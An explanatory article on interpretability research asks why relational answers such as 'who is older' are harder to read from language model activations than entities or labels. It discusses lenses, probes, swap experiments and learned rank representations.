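# Why relational answers, such as who is older, are harder to read out of a language model than names and labels

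## What would it mean to read "who is older" out of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. It computes that prediction in many arithmetical steps, none of which appear in the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, study these steps directly by recording the numbers inside the network, called activations, and trying to work out what they represent. They have become fairly good at finding some kinds of content. From the activations alone, they can often name the animal, country or arithmetic operation that a model is using at that moment, sometimes when neither the prompt nor the answer mentions it.

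It is less clear that researchers can find the outcome of a comparison inside a language model. If a text gives two people's birth years, and the next word depends on who is older, we would expect the result to exist somewhere in the network, at least briefly. Whether it is harder to find than a name is an open question, and stating that question properly requires some vocabulary.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

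Before a model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens: whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position the model keeps a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts out holding little more than the identity of the token. A stack of layers then updates it, one layer after another. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on every position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

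h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the same vector halfway through the layer, when attention has made its addition and the MLP has not. After the last layer the model rescales the vector (the "norm" step in the formulas below) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W_U, the unembedding. That gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

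Every layer adds to the same vector, called the residual stream, so later layers can use what earlier ones left there. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, illustrates this with (3 + 4) × 2. The natural way to compute it passes through seven, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The residual stream is a bottleneck between layers, so if one layer works out the seven and a later one doubles it, the seven should be in the stream in some form. An intermediate step is a result like this, which the model computes and uses to reach its output but doesn't state.

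### Probes, lenses and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from an activation. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(W h + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the numbers the researcher fits, and g converts the result into a prediction. The researcher collects activations from many examples with known labels, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If a linear probe does well on the test examples, the property is linearly decodable, which means a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts it. The researcher has to choose the property beforehand, and success shows only that the information is in the activation. Barez and colleagues point out that the later layers may never use it.

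A lens needs no labels and no choice of property. It converts an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's own last step too early:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Applying the unembedding matrix W_U to an intermediate layer amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. This assumption causes little error near the end of the network. In earlier layers it often produces gibberish, because later layers change the coordinates in which the model represents things, and W_U fits only the final coordinates.

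The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for that change. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic, and it differs from the logit lens by a single matrix:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how far each coordinate of the final residual stream moves when one nudges each coordinate of the stream at an earlier layer. For a layer ℓ,

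J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where t is the position of the nudge and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over both positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text. The result is one matrix for each layer, and as *U-Space* (2026) notes, it belongs to a particular version of a model and does not depend on the task at hand.

The averaging matters most because, on a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes an activation's general tendency to make the model output a certain word with its particular effect in that prompt. Suppose an activation represents France. Strengthening it might mainly push the output towards "Paris" in a question about capitals and towards "French" in a question about languages. Over a thousand unrelated contexts, these particular effects tend to average out, leaving the tendency to make the model output "France" itself,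 immediately or later.

Allowing for future tokens explains most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens in the tests of Gurnee and colleagues, according to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. In the review's example, a model that has just read "Michael Jordan" may already hold the concept of basketball, although "basketball" is an unlikely next token. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, shows the difference on a small scale with the open model Gemma and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

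Using one matrix everywhere limits accuracy. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a single Jacobian is accurate only for small changes around one activation, and that the average is one linear map used for all contexts. They prove that the average equals the best-fitting linear map if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Real activations are not quite Gaussian, and the layers downstream are not linear. In the model Qwen3-8B, they found that the errors from both shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, which would explain why J-lens readouts from roughly the first third of a network are mostly noise.

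Even a clean readout describes only what an activation disposes the model to say, not whether the model uses that content. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives this caution about its own J-lens results. Testing whether the model uses the content requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation partway through the computation, runs the rest of the computation, and checks whether the output changes.

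Two kinds of intervention matter most for what follows. Ablation removes a direction. If w is the direction that a probe or lens has linked to some concept, the researcher replaces h with

h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

so that nothing of h along w is left. If the model then fails at the task, the removed content probably mattered, though an imperfect removal can damage neighbouring content as well. If the model still succeeds, little follows, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

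A swap exchanges two concepts. In the J-lens version, each word has its own direction, a row of the matrix W_U J. The researcher measures how much of the activation lies along each of two words' directions, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When a swap works, it is the more informative test, because the researcher predicts a specific new output rather than just a failure. Researchers can also take the replacement from a run of the model on a different prompt, a method called activation patching.

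### Ruth, Lena and Omar

Suppose a text states that Ruth was born in Lima in 1931, Lena in Oslo in 1944 and Omar in Paris in 1958.

Ruth, Lena and Omar are the entities. The years and cities are attribute values, each describing one entity alone. Activations can hold such values in an orderly way. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found directions along which a person's birth year rises steadily. When they pushed activations along one of these directions, the model gave the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, as 1929, then 1957, then 1968.

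"Older" is the relation word. It names the comparison but doesn't give the result, so an activation can represent "older" before the model has compared anybody. The relational answer is the result the model gets by combining the values of two or more entities, and it comes in three forms.

| Form | Question | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison result | Is Ruth older than Omar? | Yes |
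| Selected entity | Which of Ruth and Omar is older? | Ruth |
| Full order | How do the three rank, oldest first? | Ruth, Lena, Omar |

None of these values appears in the text. To compute them, the model has to combine 1931 and 1958 in the right order, because the person with the earlier birth year is older.

The forms of the answer are not interchangeable, so a method that recovers one may fail on another. Changing "Is Ruth older than Omar?" to "Is Omar older than Ruth?" changes the comparison result from yes to no, but the selected entity is still Ruth. A study that tests for the yes-or-no value has therefore not tested for the name. A full order of three people is one of six possibilities and contains three pairwise comparisons.

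### Two prompts that need the same comparison

After the text about the three people, consider two ways of continuing. The name prompt is

"The older of Ruth and Omar is"

and the city prompt is

"The older of Ruth and Omar was born in the city of"

The correct next word is "Ruth" for the name prompt and "Lima" for the city prompt. Both answers depend on the same comparison, but a readout can show different things for each.

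With the name prompt, the model is about to produce "Ruth", so a lens that shows "Ruth" at the last position may only be showing the coming output. Much of the evidence about comparison in language models also comes from tests where the answer is the word the model is about to produce. In *oLMpics* (2019), an early test of what language models learn, RoBERTa-large had to fill a blank with "older" or "younger" given two birth years, and it was right 76% of the time. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used short family stories. In one, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to say what Elizabeth is to Michael, so the next word is "daughter". From about two-thirds of the way through every model they studied, the logit lens gave family words a high probability, though by no means always the correct one. This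 shows when a prediction forms, but not that the model can hold a relation without stating it and then use it for something else.

The same goes for one of the clearest positive results. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) gave a model questions such as "Is X older than Y?" and trained a five-component linear method on the activation at the last token. The method predicted the model's yes or no almost perfectly for birth and death dates, and less well for the latitudes of places. The comparison result is plainly decodable at that token, but one would expect it to be, whatever happened earlier, because the model is about to say yes or no.

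The next word after the city prompt is "Lima". If a model solves the problem in stages, it first selects Ruth and then retrieves her birthplace, without having to output "Ruth". If a readout shows that the model has selected Ruth, the word it is about to output can't explain that result, so only the city prompt can reveal the relational answer as an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt with the same structure, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for which the J-lens shows "spider" although the model's answer is "8".

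The parallel is imperfect because "Ruth" and "Omar" both occur in the city prompt, whereas "spider" does not occur in the prompt about webs. A lens may show "Ruth" only because the prompt contains it, and such a prompt echo is not evidence about the comparison. Guessing is also easier, because a model that always picked the first person named would give the right city half the time if the researcher varied the order of the names.

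### The claim, and two ways it could be true

The claim is that, while a model silently works on a problem, the problem's entities, attribute values and relation words are easier to read from the model's activations than the completed relational answer. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by looking for both kinds of content in the same model with the same tool under equal conditions. The evidence is indirect, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

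It could be true because the model does not hold the answer as a separate item. Attention assigns weights to earlier positions and copies in a weighted mixture of the information there. At the end of the city prompt, an attention module could put most of its weight on the person with the earlier birth year and copy the city from that position. The output would be correct, but the comparison would exist only as uneven weights inside one layer. No vector in the residual stream would stand for "Ruth is the older one", so no lens on it could find that answer there. The bottleneck argument about the seven does not rule this out, because it covers only results that one layer passes to another.

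The model may also hold the answer while the tools miss it. Gurnee and colleagues describe two relevant limits of the J-lens. It can directly name only concepts that have a single token, and "Ruth is older than Omar" has none. It also returns a flat list of words, without showing which attribute or role belongs to whom. Other omissions may result from how the lens is computed. *R-Lens* describes a variant that computes the Jacobian differently and reports that it picks up relevant concepts the J-lens misses entirely, though this finding concerns intermediate concepts in general, not comparisons. So the absence of a relational answer from a J-lens readout is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A probe isn't restricted to single words, but it has to be trained on labels that already contain the answer.

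The two explanations lead to different expectations. If the model holds the selected entity separately and uses it, some change to the activations should replace Ruth with Omar in that role, leave both birth years unchanged, and change the answer from "Lima" to "Paris".

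## Which parts of a model's unspoken reasoning are easy to read?

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal computation at every token position and let the rest of the computation run, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

The swap supplied an animal rather than a leg count, so the later layers apparently looked up the count for that animal. The effect is unlikely to come from a trace of "six" in the direction for "ant", because swapping the intermediate concept takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

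### Entities that the model infers

The spider prompt is a two-hop prompt, meaning the model has to identify something from a description and then recall a fact about it. Gurnee and colleagues ran the swap on 50 such prompts, each time replacing the true intermediate with a random member of the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely next word. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

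The unspoken step in the model's reasoning can be a person, just as it can be a spider. In one prompt, the model has to give the nationality of the man who wrote *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and it correctly says "Russian". "Tchaikovsky" is too long to be a single token, so the ordinary J-lens has no direction for it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built one by averaging activations from passages that lead up to the name. Swapping this direction for the one they built for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap on a Beethoven prompt changed the answer from "German" to "Russian". We would want to do something similar with Ruth and Omar, but the model can identify Ruth only by comparing her with somebody else, whereas it identifies Tchaikovsky by recalling who wrote the two ballets.

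Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with probes. For each intermediate, they constructed a probe direction without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split each probe direction into the part that a combination of 25 J-lens word directions could reproduce and the remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance.

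They then repeated the swap with each part separately, on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What they swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Plain J-lens word directions | 60% |
| J-lens part of the probe direction | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Swapping the remainder could produce the 28% indirectly, if later layers work out the new concept again and write it into the part of the stream that the J-lens reads. Holding those coordinates fixed, as in the last row, prevents this, and most of the effect disappears.

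So for entities like these, most of the probe direction lies outside what the J-lens shows, but the part it shows accounts for most of the influence on the answer. A probe could therefore succeed on a relational answer while the lens fails on the same activation, and the two results would not contradict each other. The 90 prompts were all factual, though, and it is unknown whether the split is similar for the result of a comparison.

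### Countries swap well, number words don't

If a model stores an entity in a general form, many computations should be able to use it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with groups of prompts about the same thing, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They applied the same swap to each prompt, for example France to China, and checked whether the model now gave China's capital, language and continent. This tests whether one direction can serve as the input to many questions, but not whether a lens can find an inferred entity, because "France" appears in every prompt.

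The trials covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions in each category and twelve swaps for each question. Of the 192 trials, 76 succeeded. When the researchers doubled the strength of the swap, 101 succeeded.

Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, and none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original word and ranked the answer for the replacement lower. The swap had apparently moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

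The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the original word's J-lens direction was present beforehand, measured as the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between that direction and the residual stream. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small whole numbers outside the content that the J-lens captures, or may hold them in a form that does not line up with the directions for words such as "four".

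Ages and birth years are numbers, so either explanation could affect our example. Under the first, the model could compare 1931 with 1958 in a part of the activation where a J-lens shows nothing. Under the second, the right tool could read the years, but one based on number words could not. Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year directions seem to fit the second explanation better, since pushing activations along them changed the year the model gave. But they worked with different models and did not compare their directions with J-lens ones. Many models also split numbers into separate digits, as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out, so "1931" may have no direction of its own.

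### Numbers that the model works out

Lenses can show numbers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, are not in the prompt. All three numbers are absent from the J-lens readout in roughly the first third of the network and then rise together. The number 21 reaches first place about 71% of the way through, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

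A test that did not use the J-lens gave the same order. The researchers averaged activations over many prompts in which the first intermediate was 21, did the same for prompts in which it had another value, and added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at one layer. This changed the model's answer when applied at around 71% depth and had no effect at earlier or later layers. For 42, it worked at around 79% depth.

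Swaps on a nearly identical prompt in Sonnet 4.5 are even more informative, because they substitute the same number for two different ones. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In both cases, the model did the remaining arithmetic using 63. If the swaps had merely encouraged it to output something related to 63, they should have had the same effect.

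By contrast, among the inputs, swapping the J-lens directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, and swapping the direction for 7 had only a partial effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the content the J-lens reads, and that only its result, 21, appears in that content.

In this example, the result of combining two numbers is easier to read than the numbers themselves. This counts against a general rule that values in the text are readable and computed results are not. It may also help explain why the number-word swaps failed, since they targeted numbers in the prompt rather than ones the model had computed. But a sum is a favourable case, because the sum of 4 and 17 is another number with its own name, while the result of comparing 1931 with 1958 is a yes or no, or one of two people already in the text.

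Whether the J-lens shows a number also depends on what the model is asked to do. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages with line breaks at a fixed width. When the model only had to continue a passage, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have had some record of the line length. Yet the J-lens showed essentially no numbers anywhere in the passage, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared. In one passage the model answered "46", and the same replacement changed its answer to "65".

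In a third version, the model had to give the first letter of the count. It answered "F", for "forty-six", and "S" after the swap. None of the counts was in the prompt, and across eleven passages, numbers appeared in the readout most often in this version, where the model needs a number for a further step but never outputs one.

The city prompt resembles the first-letter question because the model needs to know who is older but has to output something else. If comparisons behave like line lengths, the relational answer should be readable on the city prompt, but it might not be when a model uses people's ages only in passing, for example to continue a story naturally. This extrapolates from counting characters to comparing people, and the two tasks may well differ.

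Numeric readouts can also be approximate. When the model silently counted a line of 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". Errors of this size would matter for deciding which of two people is older if they were born in 1931 and 1932, but rarely if they were born in 1931 and 1958.

### Words for the operation

Lenses often show what kind of task the model is doing. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while computing 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The painting sentence is unrelated to these words, and the expression contains only the digits 3 and 2.

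For the multiplication in "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the researchers found a more specific operation word. The inputs to 42 included both 21 and "doubled", as if the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one step. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. "Doubled" is not in the prompt, but "* 2" is, so the model had to rephrase the operation rather than infer it.

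In a third example, the prompt asks, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small", and the model answers with the Chinese word for "big". At intermediate layers, the J-lens shows the English words "opposite", "big" and the comparative "bigger". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". None of these English words is in the prompt, although the prompt does contain the Chinese for "opposite".

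The model has found an antonym, and "bigger" is a form of that answer in another language, not the result of comparing two objects. Seeing "older" in a readout from our city prompt would not show that the model had made a comparison either. It would be even weaker evidence than "bigger", because the prompt contains the word.

Earlier research found function vectors, which represent operations such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers extract a function vector from a prompt with examples of a task, then add it to the activations on a different prompt to make the model carry out the same task there. According to Gurnee and colleagues, other studies have shown that these vectors can be read as vocabulary words, and that a small number of attention heads (units within an attention module) move them between positions. These heads are at similar depths to the heads that spread J-lens content.

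*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds a preliminary example from Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. On ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or verse, the J-lens showed tokens that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence", sometimes followed by "song" or "poem" at later layers. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. But just removing the tokens' directions did little, and the reviewer cautions that pushing activations this way can also damage the model in other ways.

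Overall, a model's operations look fairly easy to read. In our example, we should therefore expect to learn that a model is comparing ages well before we learn whom it has picked.

### One entity and one attribute

There is a mathematical reason why some facts about a single entity are easy to extract. Hernandez and colleagues studied this in 2023, in work on what they called linear relational embeddings, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as related to the J-lens. The idea is that one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can take the model's representation of a subject to its representation of an attribute:

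o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the activation for the attribute, such as "trumpet". For a relation such as "plays the instrument", W is the average of the Jacobians ∂o/∂s over a few examples, and b is a fixed vector. The same W and b should work for other musicians. Unlike the J-lens, this method needs a new map for every relation.

A linear map approximates a model's lookup for some relations but not for others. Models also correctly answer many questions for which no linear map reproduces their answers, presumably because the lookup involves steps that are not even roughly linear.

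A comparison is a harder case because it has two subjects. How much harder depends on the form of the answer. Suppose a person's birth year is itself linear in the activation x, so that

year(x) = u · x + c

for some direction u and constant c. Then A is older than B exactly when year(B) − year(A) is positive. That is a weighted sum of two activations followed by a check of its sign, so a linear probe could compute the yes-or-no result from the two activations side by side. In fact it could do so even if the model had never compared the two people.

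Selecting the older person is different. Any affine map with two inputs has the form

f(A, B) = M A + N B + k

with fixed matrices M and N and a fixed vector k. If we replace Ruth by Omar as the first input, the output changes by M(Omar − Ruth), no matter who the second input is. Now let the second input be Lena, born in 1944. Replacing Ruth (1931) by Omar (1958) has to change the answer from Ruth to Lena. But if the second input is a fourth person, Ada, born in 1920, the answer is Ada both times and must not change at all. No fixed change can do both, so no affine map selects the older person.

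The model therefore needs a nonlinear step, which attention or an MLP could supply. Methods that succeed with attributes like "trumpet" by exploiting an approximately linear lookup give little reason to expect the same success with "the older of the two", which offers no comparable lookup. The answer may still be easy to read once the model has selected Ruth, since it might store her in the same way it stores "spider".

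Linear structure can also make two-hop results look better than they are. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raises this possibility for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general "is a capital" direction. The model could then work out in parallel that the answer is a capital and that it has to do with France, and add the two, without first identifying the country. The reviewer doubts that this explains the results on Anthropic's models, because swapping the country at intermediate layers works much better in those models than swapping the capital. The evidence is less clear for Qwen.

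### Do the results hold in other models?

The reviewer and two collaborators repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed their J-lens from 25 prompts instead of a thousand, which the original paper's own tests suggest costs little accuracy, and they had to write new datasets. Their results, as the review gives them, were mixed:

- Swapping an item that the model had silently chosen from a category had a weak but positive effect on what it then named.
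- Telling the model to hold something in mind while copying text worked moderately well.
- The tests on multilingual prompts and on misspelled words replicated.
- On passages that hint at an unnamed concept, the scores looked poor. The reviewer still counts this as a success, because the dataset accepted only one word as correct and related words ranked high.
- In two-hop recall, swapping the answer was consistently more effective than swapping the intermediate.
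- The experiments on planned rhymes and on arithmetic failed.

The two-hop and arithmetic results matter most here because those tasks are the closest to finding the older of two people and then recalling a city. The reviewer suspects that the two-hop questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included linearly related pairs such as France and Paris. The reviewer also suggests that the failures may be due to experimenter error or a less capable model. Both explanations are plausible, but until someone tests them, the strongest evidence for readable intermediate steps comes from Anthropic's own models.

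The R-lens provides some independent support. It is fitted like the J-lens, except that it blocks certain terms when computing the Jacobian so that errors don't build up over many layers. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate entity reduced accuracy on 30 two-hop questions more than removing the J-lens direction did. This suggests that inferred entities affect the answers in open models too.

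The J-lens did much worse in a test on GPT-2, where the logit lens beat it at all 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on more text did not help. I think this is weak evidence about how well the J-lens finds hidden intermediate steps, because the test mainly measured how well each lens recovered the model's own next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude, too, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on that kind of measure through most of the network, even though it was better at finding intermediate steps. They attribute this to the design, because a lens that anticipates the output will tend to miss the steps before it.

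The GPT-2 test also measured how well the lenses predicted words up to five positions ahead. The J-lens did worse there too, which is harder to dismiss because it is meant to capture what the model may say later. But the words that come next in a text are still not intermediate results. The models are also tiny by current standards, at 124 and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The result does show that one shouldn't assume a J-lens works on a new model without checking it on known intermediate results.

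### None of the standard tests is about order

Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they knew in advance which intermediate concept the model should compute, and they checked whether it appeared near the top of the readout at any layer. The J-lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets, though only modestly on two-hop questions and association. The R-lens tests cover the same types of prompt except arithmetic. The examples below are from the R-lens tests, except for the arithmetic one.

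| Task type | Example | Hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop recall | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
| Multilingual | the opposite of "big", asked in Spanish | small |
| Association | a passage about strangers whispering and holding up their phones | fame |
| Misspelling | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant |
| Rhyme | a first line ending in "fog" | dog |
| Order of operations | several steps of arithmetic, as in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21 |

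None of these task types requires the model to compare two entities or put several in order. "Order of operations" refers to the sequence of the calculation, not to a ranking of its numbers. The planet question comes closest, since "fourth from the Sun" is a position in an order. But the fact that Mars is the fourth planet appears many times in any large model's training data, so the model can recall it without comparing distances.

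This omission is almost unavoidable because Gurnee and colleagues required the hidden concept in each test set to be a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The rule is sensible, since a word can enter the readout just by being mentioned. In one of their experiments, naming a concept in the prompt without any instruction put it in the readout on most trials. But the rule also excludes the city prompt, which contains the correct intermediate, "Ruth". A readout can sometimes distinguish between options that are both in the prompt, as it did when a model had to choose between repeating and switching its last move, but the six test sets don't measure how often this works.

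An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives another reason for caution. At each position in Sonnet 4.5, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero. Performance hardly changed on tasks that need only a shallow classification, a comparison or the recall of a fact. These tasks included picking the odd one out from a set of items.

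The odd-one-out result shows that a model can compare things and answer correctly with most of its J-lens content gone. Finding the older of two people is a different task, and none of the fourteen tasks in the experiment was about age. If comparing two birth years is similar, though, the name prompt might leave no trace in a J-lens readout. The city prompt adds a second hop, where J-lens content did turn out to matter.

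## How do models store an order, and where do they compare two ages?

A model can answer every question about who is older than whom without storing the answer to any of them. All it needs is one number for each person. Let r(A) be A's position on a line, with older people further along it. Then A is older than B exactly when

r(A) − r(B) > 0

Call this the rank account. Ruth, Lena and Omar could sit at 1, 0 and −1:

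| Question | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Ruth older than Lena? | 1 − 0 = 1 | Yes |
| Is Lena older than Omar? | 0 − (−1) = 1 | Yes |
| Is Ruth older than Omar? | 1 − (−1) = 2 | Yes |

Swapping the names in a question reverses the sign, so three numbers settle all six possible questions. A hundred numbers would settle 9,900.

Psychologists study stored orders with a task called transitive inference. A participant learns that Ruth is older than Lena and that Lena is older than Omar, and then has to say whether Ruth is older than Omar. The participant can answer by chaining the two statements together. If each person is stored as a position on a line, comparing Ruth's position with Omar's is enough, because any position above Lena's is also above every position below hers. For the same reason, a line can't represent a circular relation such as rock, paper, scissors.

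If models work this way, we can read the order from the stored positions before anyone asks about it, but the result of a comparison doesn't exist until the model subtracts one position from another. A birth year is already such a position, with the sign reversed, so the order of the three people in our example may just be their three attribute values.

### Learning an order from neighbours

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, tested whether a transformer forms such a line by itself. The items were 10, 15 or 20 tokens with a hidden order, and the network had one layer with two attention heads. Singh trained it to give the relation between two items, using only pairs of neighbours in both directions, and tested it on all the other pairs. With 15 items, there are 14 pairs for training and 91 for testing.

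The network got the training pairs right almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) came closer to lying on a line. Singh took the measurements when test accuracy was highest. At that point, an item's position along the direction in which the embeddings varied most had a correlation of 0.96 with its true rank. With further training, accuracy fell and the embeddings fit a line less well.

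There is a simple argument for why a line should form. Suppose the network decides by a score s_i = w · h_i, where h_i is the embedding of item i and w is a fixed direction of length one. Training on neighbours requires each score to exceed the previous one by at least some margin γ. Training also includes weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, which favours embeddings with the smallest total squared length. Each embedding has a part along w and a part at right angles to it, which we can call p_i:

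‖h_i‖² = s_i² + ‖p_i‖²

The part p_i adds length but doesn't affect any comparison, so at the optimum it is zero and every item lies on the line through w. What remains is to make the sum of the s_i² as small as possible while keeping the margins. For N items numbered from 0, the solution is

s_i = γ (i − (N − 1)/2)

For three people, this gives −γ, 0 and γ, the same evenly spaced positions as in our example. Networks Singh trained without weight decay never formed a line, as we would expect from the argument.

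In the trained networks, however, the end items lay further out than even spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour and therefore less pull towards the centre. But the end items have only one neighbour in the optimisation problem too, and its solution has equal gaps. The stretching must come from something the argument leaves out, such as the course of training or the network's attention and MLP.

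Training can also leave a trace of individual pairs. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed a simplified network with fixed random features, in which only the last linear layer learns. They trained it on an order with one exception, such as a weak team that reliably beats a strong one, and derived its output exactly. For a pair that did not occur in training, the output is r(A) − r(B). For a pair that did, it is

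m y + (1 − m)(r(A) − r(B)), where m = α / (α + 1/c)

Here y is the answer from the training data, coded as 1 or −1. α, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the network treats a pair as a unit instead of as two separate items. c is larger when training penalises large weights less. For one common type of network, α is about 0.15. If c is 10, m is 0.6, so the memorised answer gets a weight of 60% and the ranks get 40%.

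Suppose the training data compared Ruth with Lena and Lena with Omar, but never Ruth with Omar. This simplified network would contain something like a comparison result for each of the two trained pairs, but only the two ranks for Ruth and Omar.

The exception also distorts the ranks around it, which can lead to mistakes about other pairs. Cheng and Lippl found such mistakes in real language models. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on new orders, such as invented sports teams ranked by who would win. Without an exception, the models generalised from neighbouring pairs to distant ones. With an exception, they were mostly above chance on untrained pairs on the same side of it. On pairs from opposite sides, the results varied widely, and some models did worse than chance. This is good indirect evidence that the models store ranks, because if they stored a separate answer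 for every pair, there would be no obvious reason for one exception to affect the others.

### When the order is only in the prompt

These networks learned their orders during training, but the text about Ruth, Lena and Omar is new to the model. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations in small transformers with two layers of attention. The items were seven images, which we call A to G.

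When the order stayed the same throughout training, the network could store it in its weights. It learned only from neighbouring pairs, yet it answered above chance at every distance. Geerts and colleagues then examined the activations at the last token. The main axis of variation accounted for about 41% of the variance. Pairs were arranged along it by signed distance, from G against A at one end, through neighbours in the middle, to A against G at the other. A pair's position on this axis roughly corresponds to the difference r(A) − r(B). The result of the comparison is therefore readable at the last token, but the network is about to output it there anyway.

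When every sequence had a new order, the network had to work it out from the prompt, which listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers. It learned to find the matching pair and copy the answer. It failed on pairs that weren't in the list unless one of the items was at an end of the order, and its activations showed no axis of distances. Networks of the same kind learned to infer the answers for distant pairs from the prompt if their training included such pairs, so the architecture didn't prevent this.

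Another group of networks first trained on linear regression, working out the linear rule that connected number pairs in the prompt. They could then infer distant pairs from the prompt, even though they had never trained on orders. The axis of distances also reappeared, accounting for about 72% of the variance. Whether a network arranges a new order on a line therefore seems to depend a good deal on its earlier training.

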